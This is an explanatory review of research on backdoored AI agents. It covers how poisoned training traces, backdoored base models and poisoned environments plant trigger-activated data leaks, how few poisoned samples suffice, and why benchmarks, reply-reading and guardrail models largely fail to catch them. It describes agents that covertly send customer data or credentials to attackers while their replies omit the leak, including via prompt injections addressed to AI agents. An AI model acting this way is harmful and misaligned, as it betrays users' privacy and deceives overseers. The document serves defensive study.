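# Guardrail models and weight-based defences against backdoors in fine-tuned AI agents

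## What a backdoored agent is and where a defence can look

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or a company's database. Companies usually take a general-purpose model and train it further on records of the work they want done, and they often get the model, the records or both from someone else. An outside supplier can therefore plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that is trained or edited into a model and appears only when a particular cue is present. A backdoored agent does its job normally until it meets the cue, then takes a harmful extra step, such as sending its user's data to an attacker.

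Two common kinds of protection might stop this. A guardrail model is a separate classifier that labels text or actions as safe or unsafe. A weight-based defence looks for the backdoor in the model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, or in how the further training changed them. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) concluded that the four guardrail models they tried failed against a data-leaking backdoor, but in *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that three of four detection methods caught a similar one.

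### An agent at work

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop where customers write to an agent instead of a clerk. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a set of written rules and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

A customer writes to an agent that she wants to return a water bottle. The rules require the agent to establish who she is, so it asks for her email address and then issues a tool call, which is a structured request (a function name and its arguments) that the surrounding software executes. The software finds her account and gives the record to the model. The agent looks up the order, checks that it has arrived, asks her to confirm, and registers the return with another tool call. It then tells her she will get $54.04 back.

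At each step, the model receives an observation (the rules, the conversation so far and any tool results) and produces an action, either a message or a tool call. Researchers call the mapping from observations to actions the agent's policy. A trace is a recorded sequence of observations and actions.

Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to a particular job by training it further on traces. For each step in a trace, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded action more probable given the recorded observation. The procedure doesn't check whether the action served the customer. To get traces cheaply, developers often have a strong "teacher" model do the job and train a smaller "student" model on the recordings.

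In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed fine-tuning a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the developer trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model computes with W₀ + BA. The rank r can be very small. For a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288, a size that occurs in GPT-3, a rank of 4 means training about 98,000 numbers instead of 151 million. LoRA reduced the file stored for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB.

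Such an addition is a LoRA adapter, and people share adapters on public repositories alongside whole models. A weight difference, written ΔW, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the original model's, and the product BA is the simplest example. A defender can get ΔW from the adapter file alone, but once the publisher merges the adapter into the original weights, the defender needs a copy of the original to subtract.

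### The rule inside the model

One of the poisoned traces that Boisvert and colleagues print comes from this same simulated shop. A customer asks for help with her account, and the agent looks up a customer record that contains an extra line of dull administrative text. The agent then calls a tool that sends a customer's name, address and payment details to an outside server, and finishes the job as usual. The extra line is the trigger, which activates the backdoor, and the tool call is the payload, the harmful action that the backdoor produces.

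Boisvert and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a policy with two cases, where o is the observation and t the trigger:

```
π(o) = π_malicious(o)    if o contains t
π(o) = π_normal(o)       otherwise
```

The attacker wants the agent to produce the payload with high probability in the malicious case and to act as an honest agent would in the normal case. No line of code contains this condition. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) illustrates the idea with one network that does the real task, a second that detects the trigger, and a final layer that lets the second override the first. But an attacker who must deliver a model of a fixed design can't add a separate network, so training has to put both functions into the same weights, which leaves the defender no separate component to find and remove.

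The trigger can appear anywhere in the agent's observation. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers in something the environment returns, such as a page of search results. Pallakonda and colleagues used the year in the system's date as the trigger. Yang and colleagues also describe attacks that corrupt only the intermediate steps and leave the final answer correct.

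### Why ordinary tests miss it

A company usually tests a new agent by giving it typical tasks and counting the successes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that random spot-checks of this kind miss behaviour on rare inputs. Suppose the trigger occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 115 conversations, the number of tasks in the retail part of τ-bench, would have about a 1.1% chance of including it (1 − 0.9999¹¹⁵). If the trigger is a future date, the chance is zero unless someone sets the clock forward.

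Even if a test happens to set off the backdoor, the score may not show it. The τ-bench score for a task is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the final database matches the correct one, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. Copying a customer's record to an outside server doesn't change the shop's database, so an agent that leaks her data while processing her return still scores 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. Their example is an agent that returns an item without first asking the customer, and the score misses a data leak for the same reason.

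Under the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment so that users do not become suspicious. That seems too strict for agents. Yang and colleagues describe common triggers, such as a wish to buy sneakers, that ordinary customers set off without knowing it. A date trigger is absent from every conversation until the chosen year and present in all of them from then on. The attacker needs a trigger that testers don't use, or an effect that they don't measure.

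Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that nobody with only query access can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. For two special training methods, they also proved that even someone with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell the backdoored model from a clean one. These proofs rule out a general detector, but they don't show that the backdoors people train into agents in practice are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectability.

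### From stop signs to agents

Yang and colleagues credit *BadNets* with introducing backdoor attacks, in image recognition. Gu and colleagues trained a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them, yet lost less than 1% accuracy on clean images. After they retrained it on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Hubinger and colleagues later built backdoored language models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which produced harmful text on cues such as a stated year. Pallakonda and colleagues report that this behaviour persisted through safety training. Backdoor attacks on agents followed the same year, from Yang and colleagues and from Wang, Xue and colleagues. In *BadAgent* (2024), Wang, Xue and colleagues made agents misuse an operating system, a web browser and a shopping site. Their backdoors fired on at least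 85% of triggered inputs in every combination of model and task, and never on clean ones. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later shift from poisoning the training data directly to poisoning the environment in which developers collect it.

### Three ways in

Boisvert and colleagues follow the steps by which a developer builds an agent and identify three points where an attacker can enter.

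The simplest way to plant the backdoor is to supply poisoned traces. The shop gets customer service recordings from a vendor or a public repository, and the attacker, posing as a data provider, adds recordings in which the trigger is followed by the leak. These need to make up only a small share of the data.

An attacker can also publish a base model that already has a backdoor. The shop downloads it and fine-tunes it on its own clean traces, and the attacker hopes the link between trigger and payload survives. Pallakonda and colleagues study a variant in which the attacker publishes a finished agent and the victim runs it unchanged because of its benchmark scores.

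An attacker can poison the environment without access to the training data or the model. Suppose the shop has a teacher model handle practice conversations and records them. The attacker controls something the teacher reads, such as a web page or the output of a logging tool, and inserts the trigger and an instruction to leak customer data. The teacher obeys and then completes its task. Because the task succeeded, the recording passes the quality filter and enters the training set. The student model trained on it learns to serve customers but also to leak their data when the trigger appears.

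The step in which the teacher obeys is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, an attack through content the model reads while working, such as a document or web page. On its own, an injection affects only the current conversation and leaves the weights unchanged. Environment poisoning turns the injection into training data, so its effect persists in a different model. To measure what the training adds, Boisvert and colleagues showed the student the same injected text before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the student carried out the leak in 17% of τ-bench tasks and 41% of tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Afterwards, it did so in 100% and 91.65% of tasks, respectively.

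The increase is large, but the trigger in these runs was the injected instruction itself. The experiment therefore shows that poisoned recordings can make a student far more likely to follow a particular injected instruction. It does not show whether a neutral cue, with no instruction attached, would work equally well after environment poisoning.

### Four rates

Tests of attacks and defences report four rates. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 conversations. The trigger appears in 125 of them, and the agent leaks data in 100 of those. A guardrail model checks every conversation and flags 80 of the 100 with leaks and 495 of the 9,900 without.

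| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered tasks in which the agent carries out the payload | 100 of 125, or 80% |
| Task success rate | Share of ordinary tasks the agent completes | say 5,925 of 9,875, or 60% |
| Detection rate (true positive rate) | Share of malicious items a defence flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless items a defence flags | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |

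Only 80 of the guardrail's 575 alarms are real, about one in seven, even with a false positive rate of 5%. A defence's detection and false positive rates also mean little separately, since a filter that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. It also matters whether the rates are measured per tool call or per task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls and an agent makes 20 calls per task, about 18% of clean tasks will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. The attack success rate is measured with the trigger present, so it does not show how often the trigger occurs in real use.

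### Where a defender can look

The training data contains the trigger and payload together, in readable form, before any harm has happened. Someone who knew what to look for would find them quickly, but a filter lacks this information, and normal customer service traces are also full of addresses and card details. NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a large corpus may be very difficult. Often the defender doesn't have the data at all. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that people who download a model typically can't inspect its training data or compare the model with the original weights.

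Anyone who runs an agent can screen its inputs. This helps most against injected instructions, because they must include what the model should do. A backdoor trigger includes no such information and can be as plain as a date. Pallakonda and colleagues observe that cleaning the input cannot remove such a trigger unless the defender already knows what it is.

Actions are harder to disguise, since a leak needs some tool call to carry the data out. A tool-call monitor judges each call before it runs, ideally against the user's request, and its operator doesn't need to know the trigger or the weights. But few calls are malicious in themselves. Sending a customer's address to an outside server could be theft or part of booking a courier, and Boisvert and colleagues argue that only the user's goal and the earlier steps distinguish the two. A monitor also gives no warning that a model is backdoored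 before the trigger appears.

Reading the agent's final reply is a poor substitute for checking its actions. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can do harm through its intermediate steps and tool calls as well as its final text. In the main test of the *SilentCall* agents, no reply mentioned the leak. When the unmodified model was shown the same call and its result, it mentioned the leak in over 90% of replies.

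The weights contain the backdoor whether or not the trigger has appeared, so an audit could in principle find it before deployment. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and the changes that make an agent better at handling returns are mixed up with the ones that make it leak information. Defenders therefore need a reference for comparison, such as the original model, whose weights can be subtracted to give ΔW, or calibration data, which are harmless examples used to train a detector to recognise normal behaviour. One audit that Pallakonda and colleagues describe requires training a clean model in the same way as the suspect model, which they consider feasible for companies that host models but not for ordinary users.

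The choice of original model also matters. If the shop downloaded a backdoored base model and subtracts its weights from those of the fine-tuned version, the backdoor cancels out and the difference contains only the changes from the shop's own training.

A defence can look at network traffic, which lies outside the model. A rule that permits connections only to listed addresses blocks a leak to an unlisted server, whatever led the model to attempt it. This fits NIST's advice to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that an attacker who controls the output can do less damage. But traffic records reveal little about why data is moving, and some harm requires no blocked connection. Boisvert and colleagues note that if a company restricts outbound connections, an attacker could still train an agent to change permissions without authorisation, delete data, take over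 accounts, or email sensitive content through a company-approved connector.

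## How fine-tuning plants a data leak, and how little poisoned data it takes

The number of poisoned traces an attacker needs determines who can plant a backdoor. If planting a leak required poisoning half the training data, only the developer or a dominant supplier could do it. In their simulated shop, Boisvert and colleagues needed 100 poisoned conversations alongside about 4,000 clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues, with a different trigger and a smaller model, needed roughly 1,000 poisoned examples.

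### The shop and the websites

Boisvert and colleagues posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026, and a talk on it was scheduled for that May at CAIS, an ACM conference. They ran their experiments in the retail shop from τ-bench and on WebArena-Lite, a version of WebArena with 165 tasks, such as finding an order in a shop's admin panel. Their main shop agents were Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). For the website tasks, they used the 7B Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each shop experiment three times and each website experiment twice, because the website experiments cost more to run.

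Boisvert and colleagues made the shop traces by having a larger Qwen model work through the 500 training tasks ten times, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They kept only the successful conversations, which left 4,000. To poison a conversation, they inserted the trigger and, directly after it, the call that leaks the data.

For the websites, they started from 45,000 recorded steps and added altered copies of a random selection, keeping the originals in the data. In each copy, they put the trigger in the page where a human visitor would not see it and replaced the recorded action with one that sends the user's goal to an outside server. They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights, with up to five passes through the shop data and two through the website data. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the leaking call with the attacker's address in it.

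### From almost never to almost always

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Relative to the clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-bench retail | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-bench retail | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena-Lite | 225 | 0.5% | above 0%, the smallest number with any effect |
| WebArena-Lite | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

In the shop, 20 extra conversations turned a nearly harmless model into one that leaked almost every time. A shop sample is a whole conversation, while a website sample is a single step, so the sample counts of 100 and 225 are not directly comparable.

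Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned conversations, the 3B model leaked in 47% of tasks, while the 7B, 14B and 32B models each leaked in about 99.7%. The 3B model reached that level only when Boisvert and colleagues raised the poison rate to 25%. Because the three larger models all leaked in nearly every task, the results don't show whether a 32B model would need fewer poisoned conversations than a 7B one.

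The wording of the trigger made a large difference, but its length had no clear effect. On the websites, at a 5% poison rate, a trigger of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in ordinary English produced the leak 98.2% of the time, while one of the same length made of random-looking identifiers produced it 8.4% of the time. With five times as much poison, the random trigger reached 59%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that random strings lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs more examples to connect them with an action.

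This makes triggers harder to spot by their oddness, because those that look like ordinary paragraphs are easier to train than strings that would stand out on a page.

The learned rule also carried over to a different job when Boisvert and colleagues trained agents on poisoned shop conversations and tested them on τ-bench's airline tasks. With 5% poisoned data, the 7B model leaked in 82% of tasks and the 3B model in only 1%. With 50% poisoned data, the 3B model leaked in 55%.

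### Poisoned recordings that pass quality control

In environment poisoning, the attacker cannot edit the traces and has to get a teacher model to produce poisoned ones. In the website version of this experiment, those traces also had to pass a realistic filter. Copies of Llama 3.1 70B with different assigned personalities explored the sites. Every few steps, another copy wrote down a goal that would explain the explorer's latest actions. A third copy then scored how well the trace fit that goal, and the pipeline kept only traces with high scores.

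The attack got through both stages. The leak was in 1,242 of about 54,000 samples (2.3%) and, in the shop, in 200 of 4,000 (5%). Training on these samples raised attack success to over 90% on both benchmarks.

### A date as the trigger

For *SilentCall*, which appeared in September 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues had language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software chores by running commands. They then made a clean and a poisoned copy of each conversation. In the clean copy, the system message (the standing instructions the agent reads first) gives a date between 2018 and 2025. In the poisoned copy, the year is 2026 and an added tool call uploads the machine's credentials to outside storage. Apart from the date, that call and its result, the two copies are identical.

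They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3 4B and 8B on 3,181 such pairs and kept the other conversations for testing. As a control, they trained another model of each size on the clean copies alone.

When the year was 2026, every poisoned version leaked data on at least 99.6% of 1,000 test requests. With earlier years, none leaked on more than 0.6%. The control models never leaked data. In 95–97% of leaks, the agent also made the tool call the user's request required.

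The training data explain why no reply in this test mentioned the leak. Each poisoned example kept the reply from its clean copy, which had no leak to mention. The model therefore learned to describe only the legitimate work, without being told or rewarded to hide the leak. Even at a temperature of 2.0, which makes word choice very random, fewer than 0.4% of replies mentioned the leak.

Pallakonda and colleagues also added a round of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on a score for its outputs. The score rewarded the leak in 2026 and penalised it in other years. The extra training changed the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

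An earlier preprint, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026), describes nearly the same experiment, in which a 4B Qwen3 model leaked credentials when the date reached 2026. It shares four authors, the trigger, the type of payload and the smaller base model with *SilentCall*, so it is best treated as an early version of that paper and not as a second confirmation. *Sleeper Cell* presented reinforcement learning as the step that hides the leak, but the team dropped this claim in *SilentCall*. The March figures gave the claim little support, since the model without that step never mentioned the leak at temperature zero.

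*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) provides independent evidence that agents can be trained to leak data. Zhang and Pei trained agents to retrieve stored information about the user when certain terms appear and to send it out in what looks like a search request. They found that the attacker's server can use its replies to steer the rest of the conversation so that the user reveals more. Because they used 2,500 poisoned examples for each of 50 triggers in a domain, their results don't show how little data would be enough.

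### Why the number matters and the share does not

Boisvert and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data but kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of 100 poisoned conversations from the effect of a 2.5% share. To separate the two, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4B model 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

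Fine-tuning installed the leak in 63 runs, all with at least 750 poisoned examples. This minimum held even with the smallest amount of clean data, where 750 poisoned examples would make up 49% of the total. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

The share of poisoned examples in the training data predicted whether the backdoor took hold less well than their number did. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 runs with a share of 35–45%. It took hold in 21 of 24 runs with a share above 55%, but adding poisoned examples raises both their number and their share, so the number may explain this result.

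A rough calculation shows why clean data would offer so little protection. Suppose the training set has N poisoned and B clean examples, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after every b examples. One pass through the data then takes (N + B)/b updates. On average, poisoned examples make up N/(N + B) of each update. Their total contribution over the pass is the product:

```
(N + B)/b  ×  N/(N + B)  =  N/b
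```

The number of clean examples, B, cancels out because extra clean data dilutes the poison in each update but adds updates in the same proportion. Clean examples could still undo the backdoor if their updates opposed it, but an example without the trigger carries little information about what to do when the trigger appears. The calculation ignores changes in the learning rate and assumes that each example has the same effect whenever it appears in training.

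Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

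Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. In another experiment, the model needed more poisoned samples when each update contained many of them. The researchers suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates that contain poisoned samples.

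The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to every kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent's harmful actions, needs more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) suggests that it does. In its experiment, a 4B model was pretrained on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents and then went through the usual later stages of training. The trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when one success in 32 attempts counted. Using 50,000 poisoned documents did not make it more effective. The experiment used a single random seed, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why ten times 250 documents had so little effect.

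Clean data does matter for teaching the model when not to leak. In the *SilentCall* runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors leaked on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 leaked that rarely. With just 795 clean examples, the median backdoored model leaked on 94% of ordinary requests, which any test that looked at its tool calls would reveal. An attacker who supplies only a small part of a large dataset doesn't face this problem, since the developer's own clean data keeps the model from leaking on most ordinary requests.

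### Why one threshold is ten times the other

In the shop, 100 poisoned conversations were enough to produce 97% attack success, whereas the date trigger usually needed about 1,000 examples. The 90% criterion doesn't explain the difference, because the shop result exceeded it.

Some of the tenfold difference in poisoned examples comes from repetition. Boisvert and colleagues trained for up to five passes, so 100 poisoned conversations gave up to 500 exposures. Pallakonda and colleagues trained for two passes, so 1,000 examples gave 2,000 exposures. Counted in exposures, the gap could be as small as fourfold.

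The models and training methods differed too. The shop result comes from training all the weights of a 7B model, and the date result from training a LoRA adapter on a 4B model. The 4B model's smaller size probably raised the threshold, since 200 conversations weren't enough to make the 3B shop model leak reliably.

The date also looks like a harder trigger to learn. In the shop, a distinctive passage came immediately before the leaking call, and no clean conversation contained it. In *SilentCall*, the trigger is one number in the opening message, and every clean example has a similar number in the same place. Each poisoned example is paired with a clean one that differs only in the year and the leak, so the model has to learn to leak when the year is 2026 but not when it is 2025.

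No one has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributes. Chance also affects the result near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, changing only the random seed. Three ended with attack success rates between 88.6% and 99.7%, and the fourth with 23.1%. Their final training losses, which measure how well a model fits its training data, were within 0.007 of each other, so a company monitoring the training would not have noticed which models had the backdoor. None of these thresholds is a safe limit for a buyer of training data, since 40 poisoned conversations failed in a test of only one trigger, one model and one training schedule.

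### What the test scores looked like

A developer who fine-tunes on poisoned shop conversations sees the agent improve. The table gives the results of Boisvert and colleagues for both sizes.

| Training data | 3B task success | 3B attack success | 7B task success | 7B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| Clean | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% poison | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
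| 25% poison | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poison | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

Every poisoned model in Boisvert and colleagues' table scored below its cleanly trained counterpart, although they write that the two match. The largest gap for the 7B model is 6.3 points, which could be chance with 115 tasks and three trials. The developer has no clean counterpart to compare with, only the model before fine-tuning, and the poisoned agent is clearly better than that model. On the websites, task success rose from 0.6% to 17% in a 7B model that leaked every time.

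Boisvert and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on recorded traces, but many developers add reinforcement learning afterwards. They argue that rewarding completed tasks would probably leave the leak in place, and might strengthen it, because the leaking agent completes its tasks.

The *SilentCall* agents also performed well on ordinary requests, making the correct tool call 88–90% of the time, compared with about 88% for the control models and 57–60% for the models before fine-tuning. Pallakonda and colleagues also ran 18 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The 8B model averaged 55.5 before fine-tuning, 56.0 after clean fine-tuning and 55.4 after poisoned fine-tuning. The poisoned 4B model lost about seven points, but the control lost slightly more, so the poison wasn't the cause.

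Pallakonda and colleagues had hoped that four of these benchmarks might reveal the backdoor. In *Sleeper Cell*, the poisoned model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, had fallen from 0.81 to 0.57, and they had proposed such drops as a sign of tampering. But that experiment had no cleanly fine-tuned control. When they added one in *SilentCall*, the 8B model's score fell from 67.0 to 55.3 after clean training and to 55.6 after poisoned training. An alarm based on that drop would also have flagged the clean model.

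The other three benchmarks were no more useful. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models scored higher than the controls. CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes, showed differences of only a few points. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the poisoned 8B model scored 7.7 points below its control, but the 4B model was only 1.6 points below. Pallakonda and colleagues had only one control model per size, so they couldn't rule out chance. They conclude that such benchmarks measure average behaviour and so miss a conditional backdoor.

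### Outside the laboratory

A web search finds no documented case of a publicly distributed agent model with a trained-in backdoor, except those made by researchers. Backdoored language models are available for download, but their makers disclose the backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests two of these, a public reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* models and a model released for research on removing backdoors. BadSeek, the coding model from *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), was trained to slip flaws into the code it writes and was announced as a demonstration. Katie Paxton-Fear's backdoored model was also a researcher's demonstration. It cost under $100 to make, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026).

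Attackers have used model repositories to spread conventional malware. According to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Its setup code contacted the attacker's servers and downloaded more code. Six other repositories used almost the same loader. The malicious code was in the files accompanying the model, not in its weights.

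The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. A backdoor of the *SilentCall* type leaves benchmark scores and replies looking normal, and few users inspect the weights or tool calls of a model they download. A company that discovered its credentials had been stolen might never trace the theft to its agent. The laboratory studies do not help to estimate how common such models are either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about *Sleeper Agents*, and it also applies to the experiments on data leaks. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for downloadable models, but still described backdoors as something that tampering "could" produce.

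## Guardrail models as filters on training data

Developers can first try to prevent a data leak before fine-tuning, by deleting poisoned traces from the training data. Reading thousands of traces by hand is slow, so Boisvert and colleagues tested whether guardrail models could find the poisoned ones. They used four that anyone can download: Granite Guardian 3.3 from IBM, AprielGuard from ServiceNow (where most of the researchers work), Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard from OpenAI. The highest detection rate on directly poisoned traces was 7.8%.

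### What a guardrail model reads and returns

All four are language models that their developers fine-tuned to label text instead of replying to it. Each one takes the text to judge and a definition of what counts as unsafe, and outputs a short label.

According to IBM, Granite Guardian outputs yes or no for a chosen criterion, such as whether a message is a jailbreak (an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules). AprielGuard gives each text two verdicts, one for safety risks and one for adversarial attacks, which are attempts to manipulate an AI system (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, *AprielGuard*, 2025). Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on context (Qwen Team, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In strict mode, controversial content counts as unsafe.

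GPT-OSS-Safeguard labels content using a policy written by the developer, with no built-in categories. It reasons through the policy before giving a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and examples of what does and doesn't break the rules.

| Model | Built-in categories | Category closest to a data leak |
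|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Harm and eight kinds of it, three checks on answers drawn from documents, faulty tool calls | None for personal data, but developers can add a criterion |
| AprielGuard | 16 safety risks, plus adversarial attacks | Privacy infringement, including unauthorised data sharing |
| Qwen3Guard | Eight kinds of harmful content, plus jailbreaks in the input | Unauthorised disclosure of personal information |
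| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | None | Whatever the policy defines |

A leak of customer records fits the written privacy categories of AprielGuard and Qwen3Guard, but a guardrail model's training examples matter as much as its list of categories. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes 7,000 pairs of user prompts and model replies used to train the first version of the model. Three people labelled each pair under headings such as bias, violence and profanity. IBM later added synthetic examples of faulty tool calls. Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples are also prompts and replies.

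In data like this, the harm is usually visible in the wording, because someone asks for something dangerous or the model provides it. In a poisoned shop conversation, by contrast, a customer asks about her order and the agent makes a well-formed tool call containing a name and address, as it also does when it corrects a delivery address.

Only AprielGuard's developers describe training on agent workflows, including tool calls and execution traces. The workflows are part of a synthetic training set of about 328,000 samples. Kasundra and colleagues then compared guardrail models on 4,326 agent workflows, some of which contained attacks in the prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool parameters or the agent's memory. AprielGuard detected 91% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. Granite Guardian 3.3 detected 21%, compared with 81% of the attacks in public collections of prompts and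 conversations. GPT-OSS-Safeguard detected 19%, and Qwen3Guard detected 13% in strict mode. However, AprielGuard's developers built the agent benchmark themselves, and it probably resembles their training data.

A developer also has to decide how to format a trace for the guardrail model. When the input is a conversation, AprielGuard checks only the last assistant message for safety risks and the last user message for attacks, and Qwen3Guard checks only the latest query or reply. A leak halfway through a conversation therefore isn't checked unless the developer submits the trace turn by turn or, with AprielGuard, as a single document. Boisvert and colleagues don't say which format they used.

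### Directly poisoned traces

The table gives the results of Boisvert and colleagues for traces to which the attacker added the trigger and the leaking call directly.

| Model | WebArena detection rate | WebArena false positive rate | τ-bench detection rate | τ-bench false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
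| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

On WebArena, GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rate, but it flagged an even larger share of clean samples, so deleting samples at random would have worked about as well. AprielGuard flagged poisoned web samples five times as often as clean ones, but it missed almost 97% of them. On τ-bench, every model's detection rate was below its false positive rate.

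GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 51.8% of the harmless shop data because customers in τ-bench routinely give their addresses and card details. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that it worked as a broad filter for personal information. But its behaviour depends on the policy it is given, which they don't print. When Kasundra and colleagues used AprielGuard's categories as the policy, the same model had a false positive rate of only 1–2% on agent workflows. Those workflows may have contained less personal information than the shop conversations. Even so, the 51.8% comes from one policy on one dataset and could be very different with another policy or dataset.

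A better policy for the shop would allow customers to give the agent their details but forbid the agent to send those details to an unknown server. This might reduce the false alarms, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy.

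### Flagging the right turn

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data but detected less than 8% of the poisoned data, and the scoring rule probably explains most of this gap. Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the turn with the malicious content. In the shop traces from a poisoned environment, GPT-OSS-Safeguard consistently flagged the wrong turn, such as a customer's message with a card number, and missed the tool result with the attacker's instruction. These flags did not count as detections, while any flag in a clean conversation counted as a false positive.

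The rule makes sense as a test of whether a model recognises the attack. It is less suitable for predicting what a filter would remove, because a developer who deletes whole conversations doesn't need the flag to be on the right turn.

### Traces from a poisoned environment

Environment poisoning gives a filter more to detect because the recorded trace contains both the attacker's instruction to the teacher model and the leak that followed.

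| Model | WebArena detection rate | WebArena false positive rate | τ-bench detection rate | τ-bench false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate on WebArena is the only strong result in either table. The injected web text openly addressed AI agents and told them to send their goal to a server, which is close to the attacks AprielGuard learned to recognise. It detected only 3.19% of directly poisoned web samples, which contained the leak but no such instruction. This suggests it detected the instruction rather than the leak.

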